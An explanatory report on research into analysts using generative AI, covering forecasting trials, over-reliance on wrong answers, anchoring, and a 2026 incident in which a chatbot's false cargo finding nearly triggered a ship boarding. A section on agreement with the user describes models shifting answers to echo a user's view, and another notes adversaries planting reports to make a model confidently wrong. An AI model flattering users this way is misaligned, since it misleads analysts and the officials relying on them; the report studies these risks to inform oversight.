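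Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. On tasks that required understanding documents, human graders scored answers 17% higher when people had generative AI, and completion times improved by 34%. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues call the evidence mixed across these tasks and a second type, data analysis.

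### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

Company earnings offer a rare chance to score analysts on their real work. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied what happened after December 2023, when the data company FactSet gave its subscribers an AI tool called Mercury at no extra cost. Mercury answers questions using FactSet's data and produces charts. The study covers reports that 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages wrote between January 2022 and October 2024, giving nearly 47,000 pairings of a report with a US company. It compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that did not, to cancel out anything that affected all analysts equally.

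After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement, and they were no harder to read. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. If analysts' errors on a company have a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, that is about 1.6 cents a share. Xue and colleagues' revised analysis of September 2026 replaces the 59% rise in forecast errors they reported earlier.

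The loss occurred mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no loss. Xue and colleagues conclude that the AI supplied more material than busy people could check and combine. To test this, they trained a machine-learning program to predict earnings from the contents of the same reports, together with company data and other analysts' recent forecasts. The program's accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the material was sound. However, the other analysts' forecasts could have kept the program's predictions steady whatever a report contained, which weakens this evidence.

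Xue and colleagues also could not see who used Mercury, which is a major limitation of the study. They know only that a report cited FactSet, which analysts also use for ordinary data, and nobody assigned the tool at random. Reports that cited Bloomberg and two other rivals showed no similar change, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely explanation. Analysts could still have turned to FactSet for other reasons at about the same time.

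If the effect is real, an intelligence service could easily miss it, because the loss showed up only in a score for accuracy. Reviewers who check how a report handles its sources and reasoning, as ODNI's do, might well have given the later reports higher marks.

An older experiment on consultants found a similar difference between how well work reads and whether it is right. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group do tasks with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work, were 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers also designed a business case that the model was likely to get wrong. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, yet graders rated their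 written recommendations more highly.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary of what the model could do a "jagged frontier". That boundary has moved a long way since GPT-4, and a current model might easily solve the business case used in their study. Analysts still have to work out where the boundary lies for each new model, and they cannot judge this from how well its answers are written.

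### Why good and bad advice both helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked online participants on 21 November 2023 to predict what six figures would be at the end of that year, so nobody could look up the answers. The final sample was 991 people. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The comparison group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

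Average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the comparison group, and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

The table shows the error of each assistant's own forecast when the researchers asked it directly, followed by the average error of the people in each group. The errors are scaled to reflect how widely the comparison group's errors varied on that question, and lower is better.

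| Question | Good assistant's forecast | Overconfident assistant's forecast | People's error: comparison group | People's error: good assistant | People's error: overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
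| Commercial flights in a day | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The overconfident assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46%, yet the people who used it had almost no error on this scale. This is probably because many people have no idea how many flights there are in a day. Even an estimate that is 46% too high is very useful to someone who cannot say whether the number is nearer ten thousand or a million.

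Both assistants therefore probably helped by giving people a rough sense of scale. Analysts who have followed a subject for years already have that, and bad advice could well make their estimates worse. Something similar may have happened on the question about the exchange rate, which anyone can look up. People with the overconfident assistant did slightly worse on it than the comparison group.

The Bitcoin question also explains much of why the two assistants performed about equally. Schoenegger and colleagues report that without it, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison, but it fits the expectation that better advice helps more. The trial therefore does not show that the quality of advice is unimportant.

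The study also cannot show how much either assistant helped compared with having no model, because every participant had one. Participants gave single figures instead of probabilities, so the study has no result on calibration.

The model's ability to supply a known quantity also explains the most striking result in the first part of BIT's experiment, in which 3,793 people took four tests of bias and considered a moral dilemma. To test anchoring, BIT asked people whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then asked for an estimate. The true number is about 9,900. Seeing the higher figure raised the median estimate by 24,000 among people without a model, compared with 2,000 among those who received direct help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model could give people the approximate number of births, but it could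 not give an analyst the chance of a missile test in the same way.

Two of the other tests are more informative about reasoning. In the sunk cost test, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Without a model, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid in full than if they had paid a small deposit. With direct help, the gap was 16 points. The second test measured outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Participants imagined themselves as taxi drivers who had chosen the more reliable of two routes. The share who then preferred the less reliable route was 32 points higher if the journey went badly than if it went well, and direct help cut this gap to 10 points. The same bias would lead a minister to dismiss a sound 70% forecast because the event did not happen.

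In the last of the four tests, direct help made people more susceptible to the decoy effect. When BIT tried the model, the model could correctly explain that the decoy pushed people towards an expensive magazine subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the logical choice. An analyst who reads a correct explanation of a bias could easily assume that the advice that follows is free of it.

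Participants who received the help directly also took longer, with a median of nearly ten minutes for the whole survey, compared with six for those without a model. The uneven drop-out described earlier weakens all of these comparisons.

### The best models and the best forecasters

The models in these trials were poor forecasters by today's standards. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2023 tournament in which GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of a human crowd and not significantly better than random guessing. Three years later, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in tournaments.

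In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so answering them depends less on looking up data.

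Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

A live contest avoids this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters, although four of them individually beat every AI system.

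The chatbots that analysts use may not forecast as well as the best AI systems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that most of the leading systems are specialised, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions. These matter to policymakers, who may want to know, for example, whether imposing sanctions would make a missile test more or less likely.

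Models change so quickly that it is hard to keep trials of people working with them up to date. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials. The remedies described in the paper include shared libraries of tasks and systems for tracking versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model comes out. If the model is already as accurate as an expert, a repeat trial should also test the model on its own, because doing better than an unaided person is then less of an achievement.

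### Does the person add anything?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses came mainly from decision tasks, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used older kinds of AI than language models.

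Analysts both write and make decisions. A model may help them write, but reaching a key judgement is much closer to making a decision.

Averages like these may not hold for a particular analyst, as the Federal Reserve trial illustrates. In one condition of the trial, analysts had to accept the model's first answer, so the results from that condition show roughly how the model would have done alone.

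| Analyst | By hand | Model's first answer | Model, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.6% | 53.2% | 60.3% |
| B | 33.3% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| C | 72.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Working alone, Analysts A and B were less accurate than the model, but with its help they were more accurate than it was alone. Analyst C, who knew the subject best and did worst on a quiz about AI, was most accurate without the model. All three results run against the pattern in the meta-analysis. Three people are far too few to overturn that pattern, and the extra points from follow-up could be partly chance. Still, an agency that gave all three analysts the same instructions would probably have left one of them less accurate than they could have been.

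Novices seem to benefit most from a model's help, but they also seem to add the least to what the model can do alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little experience of biology on a range of hard problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On many of the tasks, however, the models did better alone than the novices did with their help.

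The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult short-answer questions, on which novices with models beat the best model alone. That result is hard to interpret because a few participants found questions from the test online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the test early.

Calibration also improved with access to the models, but remained poor. When participants said they were 100% certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Their writing became longer and slightly less clear. A manager judging by prose would have missed most of these novices' improvement, as well as the mistakes Dell'Acqua's consultants made.

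A person's forecast can also be combined with a model's without any conversation between them. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 received the median human forecast and could then revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts gave better results.

The arithmetic of the Brier score helps to explain why averaging works. For two forecasts a and b of the same event:

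Score of the average = average of the two scores − (a − b)² / 4

If an analyst gives a missile test a 40% chance and a model gives it 70%, the average is 55%. This average scores better than the mean of their two separate scores by 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225, whether or not the test takes place. The more the two forecasts differ, the larger this benefit. But averaging a strong forecaster's estimate with a weak one's can still make it less accurate. The method requires analysts to write down their own forecast before they see the model's, because otherwise their forecast will move towards the model's and averaging the two will add little.

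### Leaving some cases to the model

Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with online participants who judged whether statements were true or false. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, adjusted to be well calibrated.

Call that probability x. If the model decides the case alone, it picks the likelier answer, and its chance of being right is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. Agarwal and colleagues then measured how often people were right when they saw each value of x, which they call V(x). To get the most right answers, the model should decide a case alone whenever

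max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide the rest. Suppose the model gives a statement a 95% chance of being true. If people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time, their involvement costs five right answers in every hundred such cases.

In the experiment, this kind of loss occurred when the model's confidence was high, because people gave too much weight to their own opinion. When its confidence was low, people did better than the model, so automating everything was not the best policy either. An invented example with 100 statements shows how the policies compare. The model's confidence is 95% on 60 statements and 60% on the other 40. People who see its advice are right on 90% of the first group and 71% of the second. Without advice, they are right on 70% of the second group.

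| Who decides | Right on the 60 | Right on the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Person decides everything, with advice | 54 | 28.4 | 82.4 |
| Model decides the 60, person decides the 40 without advice | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Model decides the 60, person decides the 40 with advice | 57 | 28.4 | 85.4 |

Most of the gain comes from dividing the work between the model and people. Advice on the remaining cases adds very little, because a prediction made with only 60% confidence provides little information. Agarwal and colleagues found the same when they tested five policies in a second round of their experiment. Selective automation with advice was the most accurate, but the difference from selective automation without advice was not statistically significant. Their predictions for all five policies were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

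They also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour and the new model's assessments, without new participants. The best policy would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything.

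Some analysts' work resembles this task. A police analyst could let a model sort the tips it classifies with high confidence, if someone had scored its past answers and found that confidence justified. The case for automation, like the case for deference in general, is much weaker for questions about a foreign leader's intentions. An opponent could also exploit selective automation by planting reports that make the model confidently wrong, because no person would see those cases. A service that automates any of its sorting would need people to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases as well as the doubtful ones.

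Many services will insist that a person makes every judgement, even if that makes the judgements less accurate. The experiment is more encouraging for them, because people who had to decide every case were significantly more accurate with the model's assessment than without it. A signal with only three levels (likely false, uncertain and likely true) worked about as well as the exact probability.

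## Why users accept wrong answers

People who ask a language model for help usually adopt its answer even when it is wrong. In three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, they did so 73% of the time. The causes are harder to establish than the rate because most experiments change several things at once and few involve professionals.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), who ran the Wharton experiments, use the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection questionnaire for AI users, describes offloading as delegating a discrete task while one's own reasoning stays engaged. For example, an analyst might offload the conversion of missile ranges from miles to kilometres. It would be surrender to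 accept, without thinking about it, a model's explanation of why a state wants the missile.

More than 1,300 people, some in a university laboratory and others online, answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

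| Experiment | Correct without the model | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Average with access to the model | Wrong answers adopted after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51.3% | 79.8% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

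The accuracy figures include puzzles on which people could have consulted the model but didn't. In the first experiment, they consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad.

The 80% overstates how many right answers people lost. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points on the puzzles where it was available, and people asked for it on 53% of those puzzles. People therefore lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they received wrong advice, assuming that access made no difference to those who did not ask. In most of the other cases, they would probably have made the same mistake alone, since the model gave the wrong answer that people tend to give. These cases still count as over-reliance if people could have checked the answer,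 which here would have taken a minute of arithmetic.

People with the model rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although their accuracy was only about five points higher. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the model happened to give them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave conclude that AI now acts as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), which teaches managers, their view is that this system influences decisions today as much as the other two do. The experiments do not establish that. People's accuracy would rise and fall with the quality of any adviser they listened to, and the experiments had no group with a human adviser for comparison. The researchers also classed every case of someone adopting a wrong answer as surrender, although they could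 not observe how hard anyone had thought. Those cases would include someone who worked through the model's explanation and found it convincing.

### What pay and feedback changed

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

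Pay and feedback helped, but participants still got fewer puzzles right when the model was wrong (46%) than when they had no model (64%). Under these conditions, access to a model that was right half the time no longer improved their average score.

Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. The difference matters for analysts because an agency can, in principle, reward accuracy, but it can't tell an analyst right away whether a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions was correct.

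### Fluent and confident prose

A model's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones, so users lose a clue they rely on with human colleagues. For example, a junior analyst who has not understood the file tends to write a halting draft.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon, and instructed GPT-4 to defend a wrong ranking. It could explain, for example, that matches are crucial because oxygen is limited, even though matches need oxygen to burn. Some heavily reliant users questioned such answers, and one pointed out that there is no air on the moon, but they generally ended up accepting the model's answers.

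Fluency may also make people less willing to admit they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. This is worrying for intelligence work, where "we cannot tell from the evidence" is often the correct judgement. However, the researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they do not know whether the effect would be as large with a model that is usually right.

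These experiments also do not show why people accept wrong answers. People might trust the AI, or having an answer in front of them might make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluent text might suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give people the same wrong answer in different styles, including a clumsy one. The Wharton experiments did not do this either. Fluency is therefore a plausible cause of over-reliance, but these experiments do not show how much it contributes.

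### Starting from the model's draft

Researchers have tested anchoring on professionals. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four international policy experts analysing hour-long interviews about AI policy in India, a task similar to a policy analyst's work with transcripts.

In the first stage, the experts listed the topics that the interviews covered. Two started from 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and ended with 14 and 12, most of which matched the model's. They mostly grouped or deleted its suggestions and rarely added their own. The two experts without suggestions found 14 and 21 topics, and their combined list had 27.

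All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. The model's list did not include five of these in any form. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up only a small part of the interviews. An analyst who edits a model's list can easily see that a topic is too broad, but the list gives no sign that a topic is missing.

In the second stage, each expert labelled the paragraphs of two interviews, one unaided and one with the model's labels already in place. The table shows how closely their labels matched the model's, on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

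| Expert | Agreement, working alone | Agreement, with suggestions | Words per minute, working alone | Words per minute, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 37% | 71% | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 60% | 62% | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29% | 84% | interrupted | interrupted |

When experts saw the model's suggestions, their average agreement with it rose from 44% to 72%, and they worked more than twice as fast. Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts. The suggestions clearly influenced them, but may not have made their work worse. The task has no answer key, and a good suggestion can remind an expert of a label they would have missed. Only one expert labelled each interview without the model's help, so the study cannot show whether two unaided experts would have agreed with each other more than they did with the model.

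The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value is far below one in a billion, but the calculation treats the 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent observations when only four people labelled them. Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions, but their labels barely moved towards the model's, while Expert 1's labels moved towards the model's with little gain in speed. The size of the effect is very uncertain because so few people took part and each condition used a different interview.

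The experts' comments suggest how anchoring may develop. Those who worked with suggestions in the first stage initially questioned the model's general labels, then grew more comfortable with them as they found that many matched their own thinking. By then, they could no longer be sure which thoughts had been their own.

### Agreement with the user's own view

An answer that confirms what an analyst already thinks gives them no reason to check it. If the model's answer matches the analyst's view because the question revealed that view, it is also weaker evidence than it seems.

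Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a state will test a missile, and a model agrees. If the model is right 80% of the time and judges independently, the analyst should now be 86% sure:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

Now suppose that the model simply echoes the user half of the time and judges independently the other half. It will agree with the analyst 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 60% of the time when the analyst is wrong. Its agreement should then raise the analyst's confidence only to 69%:

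(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.69

An analyst who treats the second model like the first will write "very likely" where the evidence supports only "likely", even if neither model states anything false.

Allen and Peterson showed that models change their results to suit the user, but we learn little about how users respond to such changes from the experiments on accepting wrong answers. Shaw and Nave fixed the model's answer to each puzzle in advance, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues told the model to stand by its errors. Both studies therefore measured how people respond to a model that doesn't change its answer, but a model may more often change its answer to suit an analyst with a strong opinion.

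### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment by giving 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants were no more likely to ask the model than those without a time limit, and they adopted its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%).

Time limits made people worse at correcting the model. When people with a time limit asked the model about a puzzle and received a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 points less often than people without a limit. More of them rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Running out of time counted as an error, so some may have been on the way to the right answer. An analyst facing a deadline may similarly sense that a draft is wrong but have no time to correct it.

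A thirty-second limit on a puzzle only crudely imitates the pressure of a newsroom-like watch floor. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, describes a slower kind of pressure. He argues that digital systems that reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to sustain deep understanding and to hold back when the evidence is thin. He says this effect is unintended and rarely produces an immediate error. He is writing about digital systems in general and offers no measurements, but his argument fits the finding by Xue and colleagues that forecasts got worse mainly among financial analysts with heavy workloads.

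Time matters because checking uses it up. In a simplified form, a check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm from the error > cost of the check

If a draft has 40 references and each takes five minutes to open and read, checking them all takes 200 minutes. If 5% are wrong, the analyst will find two errors, or one per 100 minutes of work. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, finding each error takes 500 minutes on average. Many people would then stop checking, with some justification. But their readers would receive every error the better model makes, while an analyst who carefully checked all of the weaker model's references would pass on none.

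The analyst spends the 200 minutes, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on the minister or the people affected by the minister's decision. An analyst can therefore make a reasonable choice about their own time that is bad for the agency.

The Wharton results on pay fit this account, since people rejected more wrong answers when they earned more for being right. But this is weak evidence, because those people also received feedback.

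### Trust in the model and trust in oneself

In the first Wharton experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so some of the link may exist because relying on a chatbot seven times led people to describe themselves as trusting it.

Self-confidence may make users less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking on tasks where they were more confident in the AI, and more where they were more confident in themselves. They also said their effort had shifted towards checking information, fitting the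 AI's answers into their work, and overseeing the task.

Unlike the puzzle experiments, the survey covers real work, but it relies on people's own accounts of how hard they thought. It also did not measure whether the model's answers were right, so it cannot separate misplaced trust from sound judgement. Someone who trusts a model to format a table, and thinks little about it, has probably made a good decision. The concern is that people also trust the model when it is wrong.

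Self-confidence helps analysts only to the extent that it matches what they know. An overconfident analyst under-relies on the model, rejecting its good advice along with the bad.

### Does expertise protect?

The main experiment set in a national security context predates today's language models and concerns another kind of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice described as coming from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

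If that pattern holds for language models, a short introductory course might make some analysts more reliant on them. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone. Their participants were members of the public, and knowing about AI is different from knowing about aircraft.

Subject expertise should help most when it makes answers quick to check. A specialist who knows that a missile has never flown further than 1,000 kilometres will notice a claim of 3,000 without opening a file. In the Federal Reserve trial, the analyst who knew the subject best was more accurate without the model than with it, which fits this explanation but is only one person's result.

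Expertise seems to offer less protection against anchoring. The policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study knew their field well and still moved towards the model's labels. The same paper cites Haque and colleagues, who found that law enforcement officers stuck to the first map an algorithm gave them, even after researchers repeatedly encouraged them to consider alternatives. It also cites a 2001 study in which judges' sentences stayed close to the information they received first. Neither of these two cited studies involved language models. Given these findings and Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, it is unwise to assume that experience alone will protect analysts.

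General reasoning ability helps too. In the first Wharton experiment, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were much less likely to adopt wrong answers, and across all three experiments the same was true of people who enjoy effortful thinking. But the puzzles reward these traits, and being quick at arithmetic would not help an analyst judge whether an agent's report was genuine.

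### How over-reliant users behave

Most of these studies compare final answers, which show that someone accepted an error but not how. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded what 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, did as they worked with GPT-4 to rank survival items, summarise a 700-word scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The model's version of the article contained 11 planted errors, and its travel advice contained 20.

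A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers divided the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They then looked for groups that came mostly from people who had followed the model's errors closely, or from people who had largely avoided them.

| Task | More reliant users | Less reliant users |
|---|---|---|
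| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article and trip | Showed no comparable spell of early reading | Read the task page quietly near the start |
| Survival ranking | Went back to the model for each item | Read the model's answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Placed the cursor precisely and changed particular words |
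| Survival ranking | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

The early reading is the most useful of these signs for analysts. Some of the less reliant users said they had a rough outline or an idea of what they wanted to say before they turned to the model. An analyst who has read the agent's report first can compare the model's summary with it.

Some of the other signs are less informative than they look. People who paste whole paragraphs will keep the errors in them, so copying is partly a measure of the result rather than a cause of it. The patterns also varied by task, and the researchers say they have too little data to build a reliable predictor. A manager who used these patterns to monitor staff would probably wrongly flag some people who paste a paragraph and then check it carefully elsewhere.

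The setting also encouraged reliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers chose tasks that would take longer without the model. They told participants to use it and to take the work seriously, or risk a cut in pay. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that quick acceptance could reflect time management, low motivation or inexperience, and that some of it may have been a rational strategy.

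### Is it laziness?

Users accept wrong answers partly through lack of effort. Rewards and feedback cut the share of wrong answers people adopted from 80% to 58%, and people who enjoy thinking adopted fewer of them. Pay would have made little difference if everyone had already been trying as hard as they could.

Some users paused over the survival ranking and questioned the model before giving in, so laziness does not explain why they accepted its answer. One participant described discussing the reasons for a disagreement with the model and said that "it convinced me". These users tried to check the model's answer by asking the model itself, when they needed a different source. Telling them to try harder would probably have prolonged the conversation without changing the result.

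Accepting a model's advice can also be the better choice. People without a model solved only 46% of the puzzles in the first Wharton experiment, so anyone who expected GPT-4o to do better had good reason to follow it when unsure. Participants could not have known that the researchers had rigged it to fail half the time. Even the group with feedback had little chance to find out, because a person who consulted the model on half of the available puzzles would have seen only one or two wrong answers. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal.

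Intelligence work, which Martin describes as delegation, depends on this kind of deference. A minister can reasonably rely on an assessment without reading the intercepts behind it, given the service's record, its procedures and the fact that someone answers for mistakes. An analyst who relies on a model often has only a general impression that it is good.

Calling over-reliance laziness blames analysts for decisions that may be sensible given their deadlines and what they know about the tool. It also suggests that conscientious analysts are safe, but even a conscientious analyst with 40 references and an hour to check them has to leave most of them unopened.

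### From puzzles to reviewed analysis

The 73% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often intelligence analysts accept wrong answers. Analysts choose their questions, know the subject, can consult other sources and have to defend their work to colleagues, which should make them more careful than a student using a chatbot.

Other differences suggest that analysts may rely on a model more than study participants do. Most people could find a puzzle's answer and prove it with a little patience, but an analyst cannot prove what a foreign leader intends. A study session lasts minutes, while an analyst may use the same model for months and open fewer references as its answers keep turning out to be right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues add that people doing high-stakes work might defer to a model to protect themselves from blame. An analyst may find a mistake easier to explain after following the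 approved tool than after overruling it.

Participants in the experiments also see wrong answers far more often than analysts are likely to. If a model gets five questions in 100 wrong and an analyst accepts 73% of those wrong answers, fewer than four errors get through. If long experience of a reliable model raises that share to 95%, nearly five do. The second analyst is less vigilant than the participants in the Wharton study, but still passes on far fewer errors than people who see a wrong answer half the time. The acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor measure of harm, which also depends on how often the model is wrong and on which questions.

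The direction of the effects carries over best to analysts' work. People in a laboratory, students at home and policy experts at work all moved towards the model's output, and participants in the Wharton experiments grew more confident whether the model was right or wrong. The main protection these studies leave out is review by colleagues, so they don't show how well it works. A reviewer usually sees a finished report, with no record of what the analyst thought before reading the model's draft, and so has little basis for telling which judgements the analyst examined.

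## How one model's errors spread through an organisation

If an analyst accepts a model's wrong answer and puts it in a report, colleagues may believe it because they trust the analyst and the service, even if they distrust the model.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to help produce it. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it.

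*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.

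Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that it was based on the chatbot's mistake, and called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. The analyst knew the finding came from a chatbot, and so could have doubted it. Once the finding was in the usual format, readers had good reason to assume that somebody had weighed the evidence.

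The accounts do not make clear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as made up. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), says the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". If the chatbot invented an item, an analyst could have caught the error by reading the manifest. But suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. Every fact would then check out, and only someone who knew about such equipment could have objected to the conclusion.

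There were at least six points at which a check could have worked:

| Point in the process | A check that could have worked |
|---|---|
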